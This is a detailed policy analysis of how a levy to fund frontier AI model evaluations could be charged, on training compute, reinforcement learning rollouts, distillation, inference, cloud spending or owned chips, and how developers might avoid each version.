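Charging by compute band might fit better. A developer could owe one share for a model trained with between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, two shares for one between 10^27 and 10^28, and so on. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by a steady number of points each year since late 2024, while compute has multiplied, so a charge that rises in equal steps probably matches the growth in capability more closely. Most small measurement errors would also no longer change the charge, although a developer near the top of a band would have a strong reason to stay within it.

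### What better algorithms do

Compute is an imperfect measure of capability because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Suppose these improvements halve the compute needed each year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today could be matched with 5 × 10^25 next year and 1.25 × 10^25 two years after that. The last model would be as dangerous as the first and take as much work to test, but its developer would owe nothing under a levy with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

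Epoch AI ran into this problem when estimating compute from test scores. It didn't use the method for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because the model was newer than the others, and better algorithms would have made its compute look larger than it was.

Developers also differ, at any one time, in how much compute they use to reach similar capability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 and 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, though it labels the second estimate speculative. At $12 million per 10^27 FLOP, xAI would owe $6 million and Anthropic $1.8 million for models that probably needed similar amounts of testing.

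A levy per FLOP therefore rewards efficient training, which is good but doesn't reduce the evaluator's work. The reward is small if the rate only covers testing costs. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, the Mythos run described above would cost about $880 million, and a levy of about $15 million would add less than 2%. Few developers would redesign a training run to save that much. The larger effect is that developers with better algorithms would shift part of the testing cost to other developers.

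The FRONTIER Act's July text does not seem to account for the possibility that better algorithms will make smaller training runs dangerous. The official who reviews the threshold must consider advances in algorithms but can only raise the threshold, so the official could not lower it to cover those runs.

### The dispute over compute and risk

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds no consensus in the literature on whether compute thresholds are a good idea. Heim and Koessler defend them if regulators apply them well, as do Casper and colleagues. Hooker considers them poor proxies for risk and would avoid them. Bommasani and others would use them only alongside measures more closely tied to risk.

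The critics mainly argue that risk does not rise reliably with compute. *Beyond Training* summarises one critic's view that the relationship changes over time and that more compute does not always bring more risk. The critic adds that capability also depends on how people use a model after training. Brundage and colleagues call pretraining compute a good example of how a proxy can go wrong, because reinforcement learning and the compute used to run a model now matter more than they did when lawmakers first chose that proxy.

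Even people who want strict limits disagree about where danger begins. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them would ban training above a specified level of compute, and their thresholds range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

Defenders can reply that a threshold only has to decide which models deserve a closer look. The EU's law works this way. A developer above 10^25 FLOP can present evidence that its model isn't among the most advanced, and the European Commission can designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact justify it. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for capability but the most suitable approach at present. Regulators also need a metric they can measure. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* suggests that figures on how people use a model might track risk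 better than compute, but could be difficult to collect.

This is a good defence of a threshold but a much weaker defence of a levy. When a threshold catches the wrong model, a closer look can correct the mistake, but under a charge per FLOP, every error in the proxy changes what the developer pays. However, a levy doesn't have to track risk perfectly. It has to track the cost of testing, part of which is the same whatever the model can do. Compute is therefore more useful for deciding who should pay than for deciding how much they should pay.

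### Who could check the figure

Regulators mostly have to trust what developers report about their training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) looked at three jurisdictions and found that all of them rely on self-reported figures. None has an independent technical way to confirm that a figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant training run.

Outside researchers can catch only large discrepancies. Epoch AI labels its estimates "confident" when they are accurate to within a factor of three, "likely" within a factor of ten and "speculative" within a factor of thirty. For a developer that owes $12 million, even a confident estimate would allow any bill from $4 million to $36 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of the total computing capacity of five leading developers. These could show that a declared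 figure is impossibly high, but not that it is too low, since a developer can say its other chips were serving customers or running experiments.

A regulator with access to the company could do much better by using both counting methods. Engineers' records would give the number of parameters and tokens, while data-centre logs or a cloud provider's bills would give the number of chips and hours. If the hardware records imply 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and the model's design only 6 × 10^26, the developer has to explain the difference. Making these checks takes skilled staff, and regulators have few. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when the EU gained powers to demand access to frontier models in August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

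If checks on declared compute are weak, penalties must be large enough to deter false reporting. Gluck explains that New York's law imposes a penalty of $1,000 a day for false information in a disclosure, on top of any amount owed. Suppose a developer that owed $12 million under a compute levy declared half its compute and kept $6 million. If the state found out a year later, the developer would repay the $6 million and owe a penalty of $365,000. Under-reporting would be profitable on average unless the chance of discovery was above about 94%. If the state also obtained the $1 million maximum that the Act sets for some first violations, that threshold would fall to about 81%.

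Evaluators who already work inside a developer could check the records most easily, but under a fixed rate they would have a conflict of interest, since a higher compute figure would mean more money for evaluation. Apportionment removes that conflict and gives competitors a reason to challenge a suspiciously low figure, since they would pay the difference.

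## How do reinforcement learning, distillation and inference escape a training-compute charge?

A levy on final training runs would miss most of the computing used to develop a frontier model and all of the computing used after release. Developers would use reinforcement learning, distillation and long answers even without a levy, so most of the loss would come from ordinary engineering choices. Counting the inference done during reinforcement learning is an easy change and worth making. Broader changes would cover more computing, but they would tie the charge less closely to the cost of testing.

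### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own scored attempts, called rollouts, usually several at each task. Every update changes the model, so it has to keep producing new rollouts, as Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues explain in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026).

Producing a rollout is inference, much like answering a customer. A levy that counted only the operations that adjust the parameters would leave it out. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives the arithmetic for a dense model with N parameters:

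operations per rollout token = 2N to generate it + 2N for a reference model + 6N to learn from it = 10N

The reference model is usually an earlier copy of the model being trained, used to keep it from drifting too far from where it began. Some developers don't use one. Counting only the learning step would miss 40% of the operations, or 25% if there is no reference model.

The missing share grows when developers discard rollouts. They have good reason to discard some, because under one common method the model learns nothing from a task if every attempt gets the same score, even though generating those attempts used compute. If a developer keeps one rollout in ten and uses no reference model, it spends 20N operations on generation for every 6N on learning, and the narrow count misses 77% of the total.

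The gap is wider when measured in chip time. *History Rhymes* (2025) found that rollouts took 91% of processing time in training a mathematics model and 84% in training a coding model. Gholipour and colleagues measured only 49% on a workload with shorter answers and 58% with longer ones. Generation uses chips inefficiently because a model writes one token at a time, and chips that finish early often sit idle until the longest attempt ends. If rollouts were exempt, a levy on chip-hours could therefore lose far more of its base than a levy on operations.

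How much this matters depends on how much reinforcement learning a developer does, and published figures vary widely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early Chinese reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) found that reinforcement learning took 17% of the chip-hours used to develop Olmo 3, a family of open models, including experiments.

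The highest figures come from Cursor, which makes a coding tool and builds its models on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Digital Applied (2026) quotes a Cursor employee who put the company's own training at about three-quarters of the compute behind the model it released in March 2026. *Model Drop* (2026) gives a share of 85% for Composer 2.5, released in May. These figures probably overstate reinforcement learning's share, because Cursor's own training also includes continued pretraining, as Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2*. The largest developers rarely disclose how they divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

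If reinforcement learning made up half of a model's training compute and 40% of that half went uncounted, the levy would lose a fifth of its base. At reinforcement learning's early share of DeepSeek's training compute, the same undercount would have removed less than 2%.

Developers have reasons to use these methods other than avoiding a charge. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how OpenAI increased pretraining a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, after which developers turned to reinforcement learning because further pretraining was bringing little progress. The shift can still reduce what a developer owes. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, so OpenAI would have owed less for the newer model under a charge per FLOP. Epoch AI expected the drop in compute to be temporary.

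The RAISE Act counts computing for reinforcement learning, a phrase that seems broad enough to cover rollouts but doesn't mention them. A developer could avoid part of a levy by reading the phrase narrowly and reporting only the learning step. A levy should explicitly include rollouts, even those that are discarded.

### Distillation

A student model learns by imitating the answers of a stronger teacher, whose developer has already paid to find out which kinds of reasoning work. The student can also learn from every step of a worked solution, while a score in reinforcement learning may indicate only whether the final answer was right.

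The saving from distillation can be very large. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 10^27 FLOP. Another company pretrains a student with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP by the formula for dense models. It then trains the student on 16 million of the teacher's answers, the number of exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributed to Chinese laboratories in February 2026, according to Lawfare. At an assumed 5,000 tokens per answer, this adds 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the student's total.

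At $12 million per 10^27 FLOP, the teacher's developer would owe $12 million and the student's developer about $36,000. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the student's developer would owe nothing. The student would probably be weaker than the teacher in many ways. But if it came close in a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer networks, an evaluator would need to test that skill just as thoroughly.

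Developers also distil their own models, usually to sell a version that is cheaper and faster to run. The U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accepts distillation as a valid method that companies can misuse, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*. In-house distillation does not reduce levy revenue if the levy base includes the teacher model's training run. But if the levy covered only released models, a developer could keep a large teacher for internal use, sell smaller models distilled from it and pay almost nothing. Because this would look like a normal product decision, an inspector would struggle to prove that it was meant to avoid the levy.

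New York legislators tried to regulate distilled models in 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train. A model distilled from one of these also counted if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million. The 2026 amendment removed both the distillation clause and the $100 million threshold, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains.

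The old clause would have been a weak basis for a levy in any case. It defined distillation as a "supervised learning technique", which means training on examples with the answers supplied. If a teacher instead scored the student's own attempts, the method would be reinforcement learning and might fall outside the clause. The bill also counted only the cost of the final training run, which left out the teacher's training and the price of its answers. And the duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models. DeepSeek's widely cited training cost of $5.6 million would have been enough to bring a distilled model under the clause, but a developer that had spent only that much would have had no duties.

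DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure is now in dispute. On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of systematically distilling American models. Their advisory says the figure omits the cost of data DeepSeek obtained this way, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. It also alleges that Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the agencies as calling distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on China's development in AI, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

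There was no levy to avoid, so the motive, if the agencies are right, was to catch up cheaply. The case still suggests that a levy covering distillation would be hard to enforce. The advisory describes fake accounts and intermediaries that hid where requests came from, and a company that hides its requests this way won't disclose on a levy return which models it distilled. The advantage of distilling may not last. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued in April that distilled models might lose ground as American companies got better at blocking distillation.

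### More computation per answer

A finished model can do harder tasks if it uses more computation on each one. It can write out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts and keep one that passes a check. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts, and a 99% chance in 100. Real attempts are not fully independent, and someone has to be able to recognise a success, though this is often easy in hacking because the attacker either gets in or doesn't. Making 100 attempts instead of one uses 100 times the computation, but the model's training compute doesn't change, so neither does the levy.

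Extra attempts do not help when p, the chance of success on each attempt, is zero. In a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, Epoch AI agrees that adding inference often seems more efficient than adding reinforcement learning for tasks a model can already sometimes solve. But it adds that reinforcement learning can also let a model solve tasks that the earlier model could not solve with any amount of inference. Inference can therefore replace only some training.

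A developer could reduce its levy by training a model a little less and using more computation for each answer. The levy alone would rarely justify this, because the developer would save once but pay for the extra computation on every answer. Developers choose long answers because customers want better ones. In the earlier example, the levy added less than 2% to a training run that cost about $880 million, and longer answers for millions of customers could soon cost more than the levy.

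An evaluator who gives a model one attempt at each task may conclude that it can't carry out an attack, and a user with a larger budget may later find that it can. Epoch AI observes that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, so an attack that takes an expensive amount of inference this year may be affordable next year. Evaluators should therefore test with more computation than most users can afford today. This makes assessments more expensive, but a charge on training compute raises no extra money to pay for the additional testing.

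### Experiments, synthetic data and merged models

Before a final training run, developers try out many designs at smaller scale, generate synthetic data and abandon runs that go badly. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much compute spending falls outside the final runs. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, they took research spending on compute from the companies' IPO filings. They estimated the cost of the final runs from each model's FLOP, the speed and utilisation of the chips, and the price of a chip-hour. The OpenAI figures are based on press reports of documents the company showed investors. The last column below multiplies their estimates.

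| Company | Period | Research compute | Share in final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

These are shares of cost, with wide margins of error. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the final runs' share of computing operations is probably higher. Morrison and colleagues nevertheless found a similar split when they measured chip-hours directly. Experiments and failed runs took 82% of the chip-hours behind Olmo 3, leaving 18% for the final runs. The experimental share was 68.5% in pretraining and above 91% in every later stage. These percentages exclude another 4.9 million hours spent generating synthetic data on a different type of chip, because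 the hours were not comparable.

Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. On its figures, final training runs made up about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending that year, other research about two-thirds, and inference just over a quarter. A levy on final runs would have left more than nine-tenths of that spending uncharged.

The line between an experiment and the final run depends partly on how the developer labels them. A developer could train a model for two months, call that an experiment, and then start the "final run" from the parameters it produced. To prevent this, the levy could count every run whose parameters carry over into the finished model, whatever the developer calls it.

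Model merging complicates the count of training compute. Developers can combine several trained copies of a model by averaging their parameters, which takes almost no computation. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, makes four copies and trains each on a different subject with another 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Each copy has a training history of 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the American threshold, but producing the merged model took 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in total. Developers have good engineering reasons to train specialists separately, but those near a threshold would also have an incentive to do so to stay below it. The count for a merged model should include the shared base once and the additional training of every copy.

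### Counting rollouts and teachers

Adding rollouts to the compute count closes most of the gap in reinforcement learning, and it is practical because developers can log how many tokens their models generate. The charge then has to distinguish inference for training from inference for customers, and the two can overlap. A coding assistant might help a paying customer, and the developer might later train it on that session. The simplest rule is to count all generation done for training, plus any customer session that the developer later trains on.

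A compute levy avoids double-counting as long as each company pays only for operations it carried out. But a levy that used the RAISE Act's cumulative count could charge both Moonshot AI and Cursor for the same pretraining of Kimi K2.5.

Counting the computation a teacher uses to write answers adds little to the student's charge. In the example above, a teacher that uses 100 billion parameters for each token would need about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP to write all 16 million answers. Adding that to the student's total would raise its charge by about half of one percent. The student's advantage comes mainly from the teacher's training, which took about 60,000 times as much computation as writing the answers.

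Adding the teacher's training compute to the student's total would close the gap, but it would count the same run repeatedly. Suppose two developers split a $60 million levy in proportion to training compute. One trains a teacher with 10^27 FLOP and distils five small students from it, while the other trains a single model with 10^27 FLOP. If the teacher is counted once, each developer pays about $30 million. If the teacher's compute is also added to every student's total, the first developer's base is six times the second's, and it pays about $51 million. When the teacher belongs to another company, the student's developer usually can't know how much compute was used to train it, and the teacher's developer may already have paid the levy on that compute.

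A better rule is to charge a company once for each large training run it does, whether or not it releases the model. For models distilled from another company's model, the law could borrow the idea behind New York's old clause and use distillation to decide who is covered, then charge a modest fixed amount. Distillation would still be difficult to prove. Testing whether the distilled model is about as capable as a frontier model would probably be easier, and it would also catch models that became capable in other ways.

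### Charging all research compute

A charge on all research compute would cover experiments, abandoned runs, synthetic data, teacher models and every branch of a merged model. Developers would no longer gain by moving work from a final run to an experiment. The rate could also be much lower, which would leave less to gain from avoidance. Collecting $12 million from OpenAI in 2024 would have required a charge of 2.5% on its final runs but only 0.24% on all its research compute.

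It would be difficult to separate research from everything else a company does with its chips. An AI agent that writes code for a new training method is doing research, but the same agent might also fix the company's billing system. This kind of work is likely to increase. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which is a scenario and not data, projects that leading developers will use 35% of their compute for research experiments and 20% to generate synthetic data. Companies already draw such distinctions differently. Epoch AI could not tell how OpenAI separated "training" from "research" spending, so it had to add them together.

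Double-counting is easy to avoid when the levy covers all research compute, because every chip-hour has one user. But the levy would then also charge for failed experiments, which don't make a model harder to test. In the table, MiniMax spent more than Z.ai on final runs but less on research as a whole, so widening the base from final runs to all research would shift the larger charge from MiniMax to Z.ai. Neither ranking shows which company's models need more work from an evaluator.

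This base would also favour followers. Denain and Wu suggest companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because they can learn from the leaders' publications or train on their models' outputs. The evidence is mixed, since MiniMax fits that pattern and Z.ai doesn't. If the pattern holds, a company that distils would save on both the teacher's training and the experiments that made the teacher possible.

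### Charging all compute, including inference

A levy that also covered inference would count training, experiments and answers alike, so a developer could not escape it by moving work between them. It would still have to determine which company to charge for which computing. Epoch AI's figure of $1.8 billion for OpenAI's inference in 2024 presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. A charge on OpenAI's computing would miss that use. A charge on both companies would need a rule for inference that Microsoft's data centres ran for OpenAI, to avoid counting it twice.

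SpaceX rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI, so the levy would have to charge either the owner of the chips or the company using them. The user is the better choice because the owner may not know what the chips are being used for. But anyone can download and run an open model such as Kimi K2.5, and its developer may never learn how much inference takes place. A developer could therefore cut its levy bill by publishing a model's parameters and leaving others to run it, although it would also lose sales.

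The charge would also rise with a model's popularity. If twice as many people used a chatbot for homework, its developer would owe more, but the evaluator would have no more tests to run. Heavy use may increase the harm a dangerous model can do, which is an argument for charging by exposure, but it has little bearing on the cost of an assessment. The base would grow quickly too. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

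A regulator could hardly verify operations across millions of chips doing many kinds of work. In practice it would have to base the charge on chip-hours or spending, both of which appear on a cloud provider's bill.

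## Could cloud providers collect the levy on compute spending?

Cloud providers could add a levy to frontier developers' bills fairly easily. But a levy on those bills alone would miss developers that own their chips. Because there are so few frontier developers, it would probably be better to charge them directly for both rented and owned hardware, and have cloud providers report what each one bought.

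### How collection would work

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes a general tax on purchases of data-centre computing. The operator of the data centre could pass the tax on to the government, as a shop does with sales tax. The paper prefers a percentage of the price to a fixed sum per hour, because some computing is worth more than other computing. An evaluation levy could work the same way:

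1. The provider identifies customers whose spending on AI chips passes a set level, and counts companies under common ownership as one customer.
2. It adds the levy to their bills as a percentage.
3. The customer pays the whole bill, and the provider keeps the levy separate from its own revenue.
4. Each quarter, the provider sends the money to the evaluation fund with a list of who paid and how much they spent.

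The rate could be very low. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026. Raising $60 million from those two companies alone would require a levy of about 0.067% on their combined spending. Anthropic would owe about $27 million and OpenAI about $33 million.

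This method is attractive because cloud providers already issue invoices for compute, and those invoices cover training, experiments and inference. A charge on tokens would be narrower. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes charging a percentage of what developers bill for inference, with cloud providers auditing the amounts. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* objects that such a tax mostly misses training, and that companies could avoid it by moving work to computing that doesn't involve billed tokens.

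Sales taxes are easier to supervise when shops collect them, because there are far fewer shops than shoppers. Supporters can also argue that a few large cloud providers are easier to supervise than many customers, but this levy could have more collectors than payers. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, and each can buy from several providers.

A developer that buys from several providers can also stay under the spending level in the first step. If the level is $100 million, a developer could spend $80 million with each of three providers without reaching it at any of them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that providers share information to catch customers who split their work. For a levy, it would be easier to check customers against a public list of large frontier developers. New York keeps such a list, and the FRONTIER Act would create a federal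 one. Providers could charge every company on the list, however little it spent with each provider.

A fixed percentage would soon collect too much, as would a fixed charge per FLOP, because compute spending grows faster than the number of releases. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, according to Josh You's figures, so the rate that would raise $27 million from it now would have raised less than $300,000 then. Its main releases rose only from three in 2023 to five in 2025.

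Apportionment would fix the total, but providers need a rate when they bill customers, and the final rate can't be calculated until the year's total spending is known. The fund would have to set a provisional rate and correct it afterwards, as New York does for virtual currency firms. The corrections could be large, because compute spending can change quickly within a year. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). It spent more than that in the third quarter alone, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same costs.

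### What providers can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what providers can learn about their customers from billing records and basic technical data. It proposes that providers act as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers, much as banks do under money-laundering rules. The table gives the paper's assessment of what was feasible in 2024.

| Question | Could a provider answer it? |
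|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Probably, with rigorous checks on large customers |
| How much computing did a job use? | Yes, for large pretraining and inference jobs |
| Is the job pretraining or inference? | Probably, if it is large |
| What data did it use, or did the developer run a particular evaluation? | Not without seeing the customer's code or data |

To collect a levy on spending, a cloud provider needs only the customer's identity and the invoice. To collect a levy on FLOP, it would also need to know the chips' utilisation, one of the figures that *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes providers use in reports twice a year.

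The American customer checks that Heim and colleagues expected never took effect. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable models, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. The consultation closed that April, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no later step. The reporting requirement came from President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which the government has since repealed, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes.

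More recent measures mostly aim to keep American computing from China. In January 2026, a rule in the Federal Register made some licences to ship chips to China conditional on the recipient's checks on remote users. The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June, would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

The largest change came in November. Since 2009, the Commerce Department had held that export controls did not cover renting out computing power, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting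 GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. That is about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about $13 million a year to rent at $2 an hour each. Overseas data centres that serve companies in these countries must also identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

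None of these measures requires an American provider to identify an American developer. That hardly matters for Anthropic or OpenAI, since a provider selling billions of dollars of computing knows who its customer is. It matters more for a developer that buys through a shell company and isn't on the public list. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal that could help find such a developer. Providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's code.

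### Frontier work and ordinary cloud use

Developers also rent ordinary cloud services, such as storage for email and servers for websites. A levy could leave these out by charging only for AI chips. Providers would find it harder to tell what the chips are used for. A provider could probably recognise a large pretraining run but not tell whether a smaller job was an experiment for the next frontier model or a system for ranking advertisements. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classification becomes less accurate when a developer spreads training across providers. *Beyond Training* points out that close monitoring of inference also threatens users' privacy.

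The simplest approach would be to charge a listed developer for all the AI chips it rents, whatever it uses them for. That would work reasonably well for Anthropic, which spends most of its compute budget on research and much of the rest on running Claude. It would overcharge Meta and Google, which also use AI chips for products that have little to do with frontier models.

### Developers with their own data centres

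Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, do much of their computing in their own data centres, where no other company bills them for it. Suppose two developers each use $10 billion worth of computing a year, at market prices. One rents it and pays $10 million under a levy of 0.1%. The other owns its chips. It pays a chip supplier, a builder and an electricity company, but nobody bills it for computing, so it owes nothing. Their models need the same testing, but if the levy divides a fixed total between them, the company that rents pays all of it.

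Many arrangements fall between renting and owning. *Who Owns What Inside an AI Data Center (And How to Tell)* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) explains that the power, building, chips and service can each have a different owner. A developer can rent an empty building and fill it with its own machines, and the landlord then bills it for space. Meta owns data centres but also agreed in March 2026 to buy $12 billion of computing from Nebius. If Meta spread that spending evenly over five years, a 0.067% levy on the bills would cost it $1.6 million a year, compared with Anthropic's $27 million.

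No developer would build a data centre to save 0.067%, but developers may buy more of their own chips for other reasons, and each purchase would shrink the levy's base. *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (Parekh, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in October it planned to buy Google's AI chips, called TPUs. If OpenAI buys the chips outright and runs them in a leased building, their use will not appear on a cloud bill.

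Heim and colleagues argued that a company should not escape oversight by calling its computing internal, so they treated companies such as Meta as their own providers. Under a levy, such a company would collect the money from itself, and the fund would lose the independent check that made collection through providers attractive.

### Foreign providers, resellers and partners

Nebius has its headquarters in Amsterdam, so a Dutch company would have to collect an American levy. Under sales tax rules, the buyer must pay the tax directly when the seller hasn't charged it. A levy could apply the same rule to any developer that does business in the United States.

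Resale can lead to double charging. Oracle recently became the first major cloud provider outside Google to offer TPUs, according to Parekh. If a provider rents capacity for $100 million and resells it to a developer for $120 million, a levy on both transactions would count $220 million of spending. Sales taxes usually exempt purchases for resale, and a levy could do the same. The exemption would be harder to apply to Google, which sells computing, develops frontier models and rents capacity from SpaceX. The levy should cover the capacity Google uses for its own models but exempt what it rents out to cloud customers, and SpaceX may not know how much goes to each use.

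Some providers have also invested in the developers they supply, as Google and Amazon have in Anthropic. Such a provider can take shares instead of part of the price, or provide some of its investment as credits that the developer can spend only on the provider's cloud. Suppose a provider supplies $10 billion worth of computing, bills $6 billion and takes the rest in shares. A 0.1% levy on the invoice then raises $6 million instead of $10 million.

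Guarantees are harder to price. Dina (2026) reports in *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* that Google has agreed to cover up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centres it doesn't own, up from $6.5 billion the previous September. Dina describes this as a way to sell TPUs. The guarantee makes a lease less risky for the landlord, which may lower the rent and so the price of the computing, but an invoice for computing wouldn't show the guarantee's value.

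Tax authorities usually handle deals between related companies by asking what an unrelated buyer would have paid. That works well enough for ordinary rentals, but few unrelated buyers make purchases as large as Anthropic's. Downing puts Anthropic's chip contracts at $800 billion, and Parekh ties about half of Anthropic's commitments to TPUs. It would therefore be hard to determine what discount Anthropic should have received. However, the levy rate is so low that an error of $1 billion in the base would change the levy by only $670,000.

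### Charging developers for their own hardware

To cover computing that no provider bills, the law could make developers declare their own chips and pay as if they had rented them:

imputed spending = chips × hours × rental price per chip-hour

A developer with 200,000 H100s would declare 200,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $2 an hour, or about $3.5 billion a year. At 0.067% it would owe about $2.3 million. It should count every hour a chip is installed, because an inspector can check installed hours more easily than hours of use. It should subtract hours it rents to others, since those customers' spending already counts.

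The price is the weakest part of the calculation. Nvidia's chips and, increasingly, TPUs have a rental market, but a chip that a company designs only for its own use has no market price. The developer would have to work one out from its costs. Suppose each chip and its share of the building cost $40,000, running it costs $3,000 a year, and a normal return on the investment is $2,000 a year. If the equipment lasts four years, the annual cost is $15,000. If it lasts six, the annual cost is about $11,700, a third less than the $17,500 it would cost to rent a chip for a year at $2 an hour. A developer could therefore reduce its levy by assuming a longer life. The fund should prevent this by publishing a price for each type of chip.

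Purchase records would show how many chips a developer has, and the inspector could check that number against electricity meter readings. At an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 200,000 chips would draw about 280 megawatts. If the site drew 400 megawatts, the inspector would ask what was using the other 120.

Once developers declare the chips they own, they might as well declare the ones they rent on the same form. Cloud providers could report their sales to the fund, much as banks report interest payments to tax authorities, and the fund could check developers' declarations against those reports. Developers would pay after the year ended, so providers would not have to apply provisional rates to thousands of invoices. The fund would still have an independent record of rented computing, but not of owned computing.

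### Development spending as the base

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains a wider base that would cover salaries and data as well as compute. The July text defines "AI-related development expenditures" as amounts that a company pays or incurs for AI "development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation". This applies regardless of accounting treatment, so buying a data centre counts as well as renting one. Running a finished model for customers isn't included. The bill uses the figure only to decide which developers are large enough to be subject to its duties. It also requires a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering developers, and it has no rule for dividing that cost. Developers don't have to report their spending on the registration form.

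Developers would already need a rough total, because the bill adds up their spending and that of their affiliates over the previous 36 months. A rough total is enough for a company far above the threshold. A levy would need an exact one, which means dividing many shared costs:

| Cost | What the company would have to allocate | What an auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | The share used to develop AI, as opposed to serving customers | Purchase records and logs of chip use |
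| Cloud services | The same share of each bill | Invoices and providers' reports |
| Staff | The time of people who also work on other products, and the value of shares in their pay | Payroll and project records |
| Data and acquired companies | The part of the price that was for AI development | Contracts and valuations |
| Security | The share that protects models, as opposed to the rest of the business | Security budgets and staff records |

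The largest disputes would probably be about data centres. If a company spends $100 billion on them and attributes 30% to AI development, but an auditor thinks 50% is right, they disagree about $20 billion of spending. At a rate of 0.067%, this changes the levy by about $13 million, more than a fifth of a $60 million evaluation budget. A company that does little except develop AI could dispute much less of its spending.

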